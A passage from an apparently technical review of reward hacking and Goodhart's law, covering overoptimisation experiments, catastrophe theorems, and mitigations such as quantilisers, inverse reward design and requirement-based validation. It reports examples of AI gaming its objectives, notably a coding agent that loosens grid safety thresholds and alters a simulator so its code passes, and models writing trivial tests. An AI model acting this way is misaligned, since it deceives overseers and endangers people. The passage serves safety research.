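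When a proxy's error is independent of the true value, selecting answers that score above a threshold either raises the average true value or leaves it unchanged. An answer of true value v passes a threshold t if its error is at least t − v, and the probability of this never falls as v rises. Optimisation can therefore leave people worse off than no optimisation only if the error depends on the true value, as when raising the proxy uses up something people need.

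*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the usual safeguard in training on human preferences, a penalty on KL divergence from a reference model. Suppose the reference model's answers exceed a proxy score of x with probability 1/x². A policy could raise the probability of scores above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 and otherwise answer as before. This adds at least 10 to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. The extra reward comes from very rare answers with extremely high scores, and the policy's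 true value hardly changes. In general, if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

To see whether this applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in most samples, but the distribution was ambiguous in one sample made of random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If 1% of answers had used the best sequence they found, the average score would have risen by less than 0.03, with a large KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

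These results suggest that the errors were light-tailed, but the researchers could measure only the scores, not the errors. They also expect real errors to depend on the true value, whereas their reassuring theorem assumes that they don't. The harmful policies are only one of many families that score well, so training may not find them, and a reward with an upper limit rules them out.

### Measuring the rise and fall

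Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect for reward models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as the preferred answer. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, they could check the gold score at every stage.

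They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n selection, the standard formula for the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With the initial policy's average gold score set to zero, the scores followed two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

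The numbers α and β depend on the reward model and the method. With both methods, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be exact for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

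The αd term matches the earlier example with normal errors, where true value rises roughly in proportion to the square root of ln n. Since the regressional mechanism alone would never lower the gold score, Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to the extremal mechanism. As the policy moves away from the answers the reward model learned from, the link between proxy and gold scores weakens.

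The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, still fitted when tested up to n = 60,000. This makes it more credible than a curve fitted after the fact. The reinforcement learning formula had no such advance test, although it also extrapolated well from the early part of each run.

Larger proxy reward models gave better gold scores. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size and β fell, so a larger reward model could be optimised further before the gold score dropped. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times did not help.

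Policy size seemed to have little effect on overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher score, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about how overoptimisation changes as policies become more capable.

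KL divergence is also a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection, both to reach the peak gold score and to go beyond that peak. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### A riddle with a gold score

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 described a tornado and had a higher proxy score, but its gold score was −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

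Single prompts don't follow the average curve closely, so the recovery at the end isn't surprising. The pothole answer is more revealing, because the gold model scored it higher than the correct answer. The gold model is a proxy for human judgement, so the experiment measures only the gap between one reward model and another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. They also did not expect models of that time to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

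### A test with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design on a larger scale and filled a gap in it. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain grows as

√( min(ln M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence.

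Their theory treats the true values of answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply to any policy, however it uses the data. First, the gain can't exceed K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and choosing t to minimise this bound gives σ√(2K). This limit explains the early rise in proportion to d. Second, M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and nothing in the data distinguishes among the rest, so the gain can't exceed roughly the largest of 2M normal draws. That limit grows with √(ln M), so increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

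By this account, developers should let K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one gives the policy room to exploit errors with no prospect of further gain.

In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n selection reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the predicted formula explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A formula proportional to ln M explained 99.0%, one proportional to √M 80.3%, and a straight line in M 57.1%.

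These figures clearly rule out fast growth, but for the smallest proxy they barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. With noisy labels, ln M fitted that proxy slightly better. With noise-free labels, the predicted formula had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies.

The theory predicts a ceiling but doesn't explain the fall after the peak. In the theory, an answer's proxy score is the best estimate of its true value given the data, so a higher average proxy score always means a higher average true value. Real reward models don't estimate true value this well. The experiments used no human judges or reinforcement learning, so they don't test the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues cite separate work in which methods without a reward model showed the same rise and fall.

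### When a proxy can't be hacked

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy would be safe to optimise without limit. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) restates their definition, under which a proxy is hackable if there are two policies where one scores strictly higher on the proxy and the other scores strictly higher on the true reward.

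A proxy can rank single outcomes correctly and still be hackable. Squaring the rewards, as in the earlier section on reinforcement learning, keeps the outcomes in order but makes some gambles look better than a guaranteed reward that is worth more. The squared reward would be safe, though, if every policy had to produce one fixed outcome.

If a policy can choose any mixture of answers, its expected reward is a weighted average of the answers' rewards. Two reward functions will then rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, or one gives every policy the same score. Skalse's group showed, as Aouad and colleagues summarise the result, that a useful proxy that can't be hacked must rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

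This is a strict standard, and almost every proxy fails it. Failing it may not matter much, though, because one pair of policies in the wrong order is enough to fail. Training may never compare those two policies, or the difference between them may be trivial. Marklund and colleagues similarly object that hackability doesn't determine whether training will produce a good or bad policy.

### Leaving something out

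In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied proxies that leave out some of the things people care about. As Gao and colleagues summarise the result, optimising such a proxy leads, under certain conditions, to an unlimited loss of value whatever optimisation method is used. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) stresses that the danger arises when the system uses resources optimally for an incomplete goal.

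An example shows how limited resources produce this result. A software team has ten hours a day and spends three on new features and three on security, leaving four idle. The true value is ln(feature hours) + ln(security hours), so each extra hour on an activity adds less than the one before, and the value falls without limit as the hours spent on either activity approach zero. The proxy counts only feature hours.

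| Feature hours | Security hours | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.6 |

At first the optimiser uses the idle hours, and everyone benefits. Once those run out, it can add features only by reducing security. Unlike in the selection example, the error here depends on the true value, so the result can be much worse than doing nothing.

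The disaster also depends on two conditions: the two activities share a fixed budget, and the loss from neglecting security has no limit. Giving security even a small weight in the proxy would prevent it. If the proxy were ln(feature hours) + 0.1 × ln(security hours), the optimiser would spend about 0.9 hours on security, and the true value would be 2.1, slightly worse than at the starting point.

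### A theorem about catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much a designer would have to specify to make an objective safe for an extremely capable agent. They study consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes, unlike objectives such as imitating people, which score actions directly. They assume the agent knows exactly how its environment works and always chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

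Marklund and colleagues compare its performance with two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by a random neural network will probably fall over and lie still, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value of skilfully optimising an objective unrelated to what people want. A very capable robot doing that might make the world uninhabitable for people. The researchers call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v chosen between these baselines.

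Information matters because the designer has to write the objective before knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Suppose outcomes are divided at random into a million classes, and only one class will be reachable. The agent will choose the outcome in that class with the highest proxy score. To be safe in every case, the objective must give a good outcome the highest score in each class. If outcomes are good or bad independently, specifying a good outcome in one class doesn't help with the others. If one outcome in 100 is good, identifying a good one takes about 6.6 bits, so covering every class takes about 6.6 million bits.

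The general theorem has the same form. For performance to reach the threshold v, the information that the proxy contains about the true reward must be at least

(1/a) × KL( v ‖ u )

Here a is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over possible environments, and u is the value of optimising an unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that value. KL(v ‖ u) is the divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities v and u. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are independent of what the agent can attain.

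For example, if v is 0.5, u is 0.01 and a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the 300,000 comparisons in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues would supply far too few. Language models learn from much more than 290 megabytes of text, but only part of the information in it concerns what people want.

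Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for a coding agent, with terabytes needed to describe one outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to cover. Needing a terabyte for one outcome would require an extraordinarily small u, because halving u adds only about v bits, or half a bit in this example. No one has measured a or u for a real system, so the theorem shows how the required information depends on them, but not that obtaining it is infeasible.

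A companion theorem covers an agent with limited capability, whose optimisation is weakened by a penalty for moving away from the uninformed policies. If some of those policies are better than others in the true environment, then for any amount of information, however small, some combination of proxy and penalty strength does better than no information. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem gives no method for finding that combination and does not guarantee that a proxy already in use has a safe penalty strength.

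### What counts as catastrophic

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues later rejected one of these baselines, the value of competently pursuing an unrelated goal, which an early version of the catastrophe paper had relied on. Whether that value is terrible depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. The theorem's inequality still follows from its assumptions, but calling everything below the threshold a catastrophe needs a separate argument.

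Their new definition starts from the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Falling below this baseline is harmful but may be trivial, as when a robot knocks over a vase. The new second reference point, called the orthogonal value, is the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, for example, people might spend years building a city. Filling the world with random blocks would destroy the city, but would be very unlikely to produce something the builders actively hate. Performance V is then catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

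V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In a small grid world where past human activity has brought things close to a good location, Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline value of 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0. A result of 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree 0.5, because it undoes half of the benefit. This gives a scale that hackability lacks, but it doesn't make the outcomes of real systems easier to predict, and a drop in the grid world isn't a disaster in any ordinary sense, as they admit.

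### How closely the conditions match real training

Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial methods. This claim holds for the step from limited data to limited information, but several other conditions describe real systems poorly.

The assumption about independent rewards is the most important. Under this assumption, learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other blackout, whereas language models generalise across such cases easily, if imperfectly. A version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, and replaces a with the probability of reaching some outcome in a group. If "the power grid runs normally" were one group, a capable agent could reach it in almost any environment, so 1/a would be close to 1 and little information would be required. Marklund and colleagues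 reply that similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, so a group is no easier to reach than one of its members. That is plausible for narrow groups but much less so for broad ones, and how broad a group a trained model can recognise is an empirical question.

The theorem also assumes a perfect optimiser. Policy-gradient training learns only from behaviour that the system tries, and developers usually stop it early and then fix the weights. Marklund and colleagues note that such a system doesn't explicitly optimise an outcome-based objective when in use, but they leave open whether it might behave as if it did. Pretraining and fine-tuning on examples are closer to imitation than to optimising the objectives in the theorem. Reinforcement learning on long tasks with a final test is closer to the theorem, because it rewards results that the designers may not know how to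 achieve.

Finally, the objective in the theorem never changes, whereas developers revise theirs. The most common reply to such arguments is that most known cases of reward hacking were benign and developers fixed them by changing the objective. The boat that circled for points harmed nobody, a penalty on speed stopped most of the robot's drift, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Marklund and colleagues accept both points, but answer that although designers can correct any particular fault once they have found it, they can't list every possible fault in advance.

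The record supports the reply for systems of limited capability. It is weaker evidence about more capable ones, partly because people can only report the failures they notice, and partly because recent ones have been less benign, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Evidence on whether capability makes the problem worse is mixed. The larger policy in the 2022 experiments did not overoptimise more than the smaller one, but Gao and colleagues cite work by Alexander Pan and others that found abrupt changes in behaviour in some reinforcement learning environments.

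Correcting the objective afterwards also requires someone to notice the fault while there is still time to act. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages few and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both measures improve while the risk of a major blackout grows, and the blackout might be the first sign that the objective was wrong.

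## Training when the objective is known to be incomplete

Developers who know that an objective is incomplete can act before a failure shows what is missing. They can limit how strongly training optimises the objective, have the system treat it as uncertain, judge actions as well as results, or replace one objective with many. Each method assumes something about where the objective's errors lie. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, keeps the flawed reward and changes what the model learns from it.

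### Stopping early and staying close

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. The simplest remedy is to stop near the peak, either by ending training early or by strengthening the KL penalty. To find the peak, developers need a measure of quality that training hasn't used, such as fresh human ratings.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example with five possible outputs and two proxies. The reference policy has an average true reward of 0.31. Optimising the first proxy raises this to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40, so stopping at the right point more than doubles the true reward. Optimising the second proxy lowers the true reward from the start, because that proxy gives too high a score to an output that the policy can favour without moving far from the reference. One policy that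 stays fairly close to the reference has a proxy reward of 0.87 but a true reward of 0.04. Staying close to the reference therefore helps only if the proxy is reliable near it.

Developers can partly check in advance how optimising a proxy will change true value. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the reward gained by the best policy under a KL penalty equals a covariance that depends only on the reference model. That policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its proxy score. Average true value changes by the covariance between true value and this factor across the reference model's answers. With a weak penalty, the factor is tiny for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the covariance depends on a few answers that a modest sample may not contain.

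*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that limiting optimisation is worthwhile, because doing so restricts an agent's planning even where the objective is right.

### Quantilisers

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves on average, so the policy can still make a very rare answer millions of times more likely while barely increasing the penalty. A quantiliser limits how much more likely each individual action can become. It starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions people take in the same job, and ranks those actions by their score under the objective. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, choosing common actions more often than rare ones.

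Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser chooses only among actions that make up a tenth of the trusted distribution's probability. No action can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high.

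Suppose a company uses software to choose among the kinds of business deals its staff make, and the objective counts profit but not damage to other people. One staff deal in 1,000 causes £5,000 of damage, an average of £5 per deal. In the worst case, all the damaging deals are among the most profitable tenth. They then make up one in 100 of the deals in that tenth, so a deal picked at random from it has an expected damage of £50.

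| Fraction q | Highest expected damage per deal | Extra profit needed to be sure of matching the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the staff) | £5 | £0 |
| 0.1 | £50 | £45 |
| 0.01 | £500 | £495 |
| 0.001 | £5,000 | £4,995 |

A system that simply maximised profit could choose a damaging deal every time, or invent a worse one that no employee would make.

Best-of-10 selection has the same limit, because an action is at most ten times as likely to appear among ten draws as in a single draw. But Taylor proved that no method outperforms quantilisation under such a limit. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the best of ten answers has an average true value of 1.1, while a random answer from the top tenth averages 1.2.

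Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the conditions for the guarantee. The trusted actions must do little unmeasured harm on average, and the amount by which the objective can underrate an action must be limited. Suppose half of the staff's deals did £1,000 of unmeasured harm and the other half did £1,000 of unmeasured good. The average harm would be zero, but a quantiliser that selected only the harmful deals would do £1,000 of harm each time. If the objective's errors have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

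Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor objectives. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score depended on how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximise that score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers beat the maximising agents in all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only task the guarantee covered. The top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games was only about four games, which may have been too few to learn from.

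The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. If a system picks each of five successive actions from the top tenth, it can make a particular sequence 100,000 times as likely as people would. Taylor found that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution should come from. Records of human work are an obvious source for ordinary tasks, but none exist for tasks nobody has done.

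### Treating the reward as evidence

Engineers write a reward with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward as evidence about what the engineers wanted in those situations, rather than as a definition of what they want everywhere.

In their example, a designer expects a robot to cross only grass and dirt on its way to a target, so the reward doesn't mention lava. The method considers many candidates for the true reward. It assumes that a designer who wanted candidate w would choose a written reward with a probability that grows in proportion to

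e^(β × V)

Here V is the value, according to w, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate. Candidates that favour grass become less likely, because the written reward makes the robot avoid grass. The training environment had no lava, so candidates that differ only about lava stay as likely as before.

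The robot may still cross the lava even if it is uncertain what lava is worth. Suppose a short route through lava earns 8 points plus whatever lava is worth, a long route around it earns 5, and lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The short route is better on average, by 8 to 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot compare the routes by their worst possible results, which are −2 for the short route and 5 for the long one, so it takes the long route.

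Comparing candidate rewards in this way requires a common zero point. Adding 100 to every route's reward under one candidate wouldn't change which route scores highest under it, but it would stop that candidate from ever being the worst case. The best zero point tested was the average behaviour that the written reward produced in training.

On small simulated maps, lava covered none of the training terrain and 5% of the test terrain. Robots that took the reward literally often crossed lava, while those using the new method largely avoided it, even when they received 50 raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Inference became harder for the new method because the behaviour it learned from now depended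 on the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of the sensor readings.

The same caution makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including things its designer would like, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer about unclear cases will be an important next step. Their method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can observe. Comparing candidate rewards requires solving many planning problems, which is slow in complex environments.

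### Discounting disputed scores

With a learned reward, developers can estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. Averaging the models also removes some of their errors. In the earlier best-of-n example, the true value and the proxy's error each had a variance of 1, so half of a high score reflected real quality. Averaging four models with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.25 and raises that share to 80%. But if half of each model's error variance comes from a mistake they all share, averaging more models can't raise the share above 67%.

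*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that combining reward models reduces reward hacking. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites earlier work that concluded more cautiously that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors, such as a preference for flattery learned from the raters.

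Another option is to lower the score of each answer the reward model is unsure about, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does for best-of-n selection. This can allow an unusual answer that the reward model judges reliably, whereas a KL penalty counts against any answer the reference model would rarely give.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement among models with disagreement among people. The system scores an action as

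μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here μ is the average of several estimates of the action's long-term value, σ_m is the standard deviation of those estimates, and σ_h is the standard deviation of people's ratings. λ, α and β set the strength of the discount. With λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, an action with an estimated value of 6 and both deviations at 2 scores 1.2. An action with an estimated value of 3 and both deviations at 0.2 scores 2.1, so the system prefers it.

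The formula raises the score of an uncertain action when its value is negative. An action with a value of −10 and both deviations at 2 scores −2, which is higher than the −3 scored by an action with a value of −3 and no uncertainty. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values.

The main test used a grid of 100 squares with three traps, which gave a high observed reward but counted against the true objective. Over the last 100 training episodes, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times and the discounting agent 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. A test on a smaller grid showed that the benefit came from acting on the uncertainty. Estimating both kinds of uncertainty without discounting reduced trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5, while adding the discount brought them close to zero.

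An agent can avoid traps and still fail at the task. On the smaller grid, the discounting agent's true return was −4.0, which was better than the standard agent's −19.8 but still negative, even though reaching the goal was worth 10. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, but its own averages of 9.1 and −4.0 imply a gap of at least 13.1.

The human ratings were simulated, and one of the three simulated raters gave erratic scores specifically at the traps. The experiment therefore shows that discounting works when disagreement marks where the reward is wrong, but not that real disagreement marks those places. In the hospital study, several models could have agreed closely about a patient's future costs, and cost would still have been the wrong label.

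### Judging actions as well as outcomes

An objective can score a system's actions instead of their results. Imitation learning does this by rewarding the system for acting as people did. An imitator gains nothing by tampering with a test unless the people it copies did so too, but it also learns their faults, such as rolling through stop signs.

A less strict approach, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is to ignore results beyond a short horizon during training and use an overseer's approval of each step instead. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and others in which this prevented multi-step reward hacking, including in a programming task.

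Suppose a model first writes tests and then writes a program that has to pass them. The program has a 60% chance of passing thorough tests and a 95% chance of passing trivial ones. Training favours trivial tests if the first step is rewarded for the final result, but thorough tests if that step is rewarded only with an overseer's rating of the tests, say 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.2 for trivial ones. The model is still rewarded in the second step for passing, but by then it can't change the tests.

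This protection doesn't stop a trick that fits into a single step and convinces the overseer. It also fails if the overseer rates each step by the results it later produced, because each step then indirectly gets credit for the final result.

Rating steps can also make a system less capable. In the experiment with tool-using transformers, rewarding immediate progress led to a worse strategy than rewarding only the final answer. An overseer who understood the plan could have approved the better actions. People can often recognise a good step they wouldn't have thought of, so a system trained on approval can do better than one that only imitates. But people won't approve a step if nobody can see its value in advance. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer who rewards outcomes can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. A system limited to steps its teachers approve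 may never find that cure.

### Many requirements in place of one average

The set of requirements described earlier for a cow detector is an example of what Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call Aligned-PAC learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that a guarantee holds with high probability and to within a small error. Ordinary PAC learning concerns whether success on some examples carries over to new examples, and Aligned-PAC learning also concerns whether success on some requirements carries over to new ones.

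A requirement consists of a loss ℓ, a distribution of examples D and a threshold τ. A model h meets the requirement if its average loss on examples from D is no higher than τ. The requirements themselves come from a distribution T, and the aim is to minimise

the probability, for (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T, that E ℓ(h, x) > τ, for x drawn from D

Ordinary learning is the special case with a single requirement and a score that is simply the average loss.

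The example of the self-driving car that imitates people shows why the thresholds matter. In the table below, the loss is the log loss on the human driver's choice. Hazards make up one case in 10,000, and the human driver always avoids the obstacle.

| | Loss on routine driving | Probability of hitting a hazard | Average loss over all driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.500 | 50% | 0.50002 |
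| Model B | 0.501 | 1% | 0.50095 |

Model A has the lower average loss, although it hits half of the obstacles. Suppose engineers instead set two requirements, a loss of at most 0.51 on routine driving and a collision rate of at most 2% on a separate set of hazards. Model B meets both, but A fails the second. Improving A's routine driving further can't help it, because a model gains nothing by exceeding a requirement it already meets. The engineers can also give the hazard requirement a large share of T, even if hazards are rare on the road.

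### Measuring the misalignment gap

A model may meet the requirements it was trained on and fail others. To measure this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, and score each requirement by its squared excess, which is zero if the average loss is within the threshold and otherwise the square of the difference between them. The misalignment gap is the average squared excess over all requirements in T minus the average over the training requirements.

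Their simplest validation method estimates the two averages separately. It draws N new requirements from T and tests the finished model on k examples of each. It then picks N times at random from the training requirements and tests the model on k new examples each time. For an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to take

N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up

With a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is 3,506 and k is 10, so the method needs 3,506 new requirements and 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

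The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that, with the required confidence, averaging over 3,506 requirements leaves an error of at most 0.025 in each average. Using only ten examples per requirement adds at most another 0.025, because results that exceed a threshold by chance count as violations, and results below it don't offset them. Each average is therefore accurate to within 0.05, and the difference between the two averages to within 0.1.

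A tolerance of 0.1 is loose on this scale, because a model that exceeded every threshold by 0.3 would have an average squared excess of only 0.09. Reducing the tolerance ε to 0.01 would take about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples. A more elaborate method tests most requirements on very few examples and only some on many, so the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on this rate in general, for either examples or requirements.

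A pass-or-fail test needs far less data. An engineer draws 60 requirements, tests the model on 35 examples of each, and accepts it only if it passes all 60. This takes 2,100 examples. Suppose the model violates more than 10% of the requirements in T by more than 0.1. Each such violation has at least an even chance of showing up in 35 examples, so the model has at least a 5% chance of failing each requirement drawn. Its chance of passing all 60 is then at most 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. A good model can also fail by chance, especially if its losses lie close to the thresholds.

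### Training on requirements and choosing them

Gradient descent can't minimise the number of failed requirements directly, for the same reason it can't minimise the 0-1 loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead train a model on a weighted average of the losses, raise the weights of the requirements it does badly on, and train again. This resembles worst-group training, but each requirement can have its own loss and threshold. The final system picks one of the trained models at random each time someone uses it.

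They prove that this system meets every training requirement on average, provided that a single model could meet them all with a margin and each round of training comes close to the best possible result for its weights. The proof covers only the average over the random choice of model, so an individual model in the collection could still be unsafe. The number of rounds can also be very large: with 100 requirements, 95% confidence and a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, the simplest version of the theorem requires about 24,000. Using more examples in each round would lower this number, but it would still be impractical for large models.

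This theorem covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model must train on before it will satisfy new ones. The validation methods can detect a failure to generalise but don't prevent it. An engineer who uses the results to choose or change the model needs new data for the next test.

The engineers must also choose a distribution of requirements that represents what people want. Thousands of requirements could still omit an important situation if they are near-duplicates. More varied requirements would supply more of the information needed under the catastrophe theorem, but the validation results apply only to the distribution the engineers chose. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but note that the system might share blind spots with the model it is testing.

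### Where the check is exact

Training on machine-verified proofs avoids much of this difficulty, because a sound checker accepts only valid proofs, however strange they look. Developers do not need to stop training early or keep the model close to human proofs, because searching harder can only produce more valid proofs.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a model can optimise code, pass every supplied test and still leave a bug that appears on an untested input. A formal proof about a program can cover every possible input, but it proves only what the specification states. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that each item in the output be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker would correctly accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain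 exactly the same items as the input.
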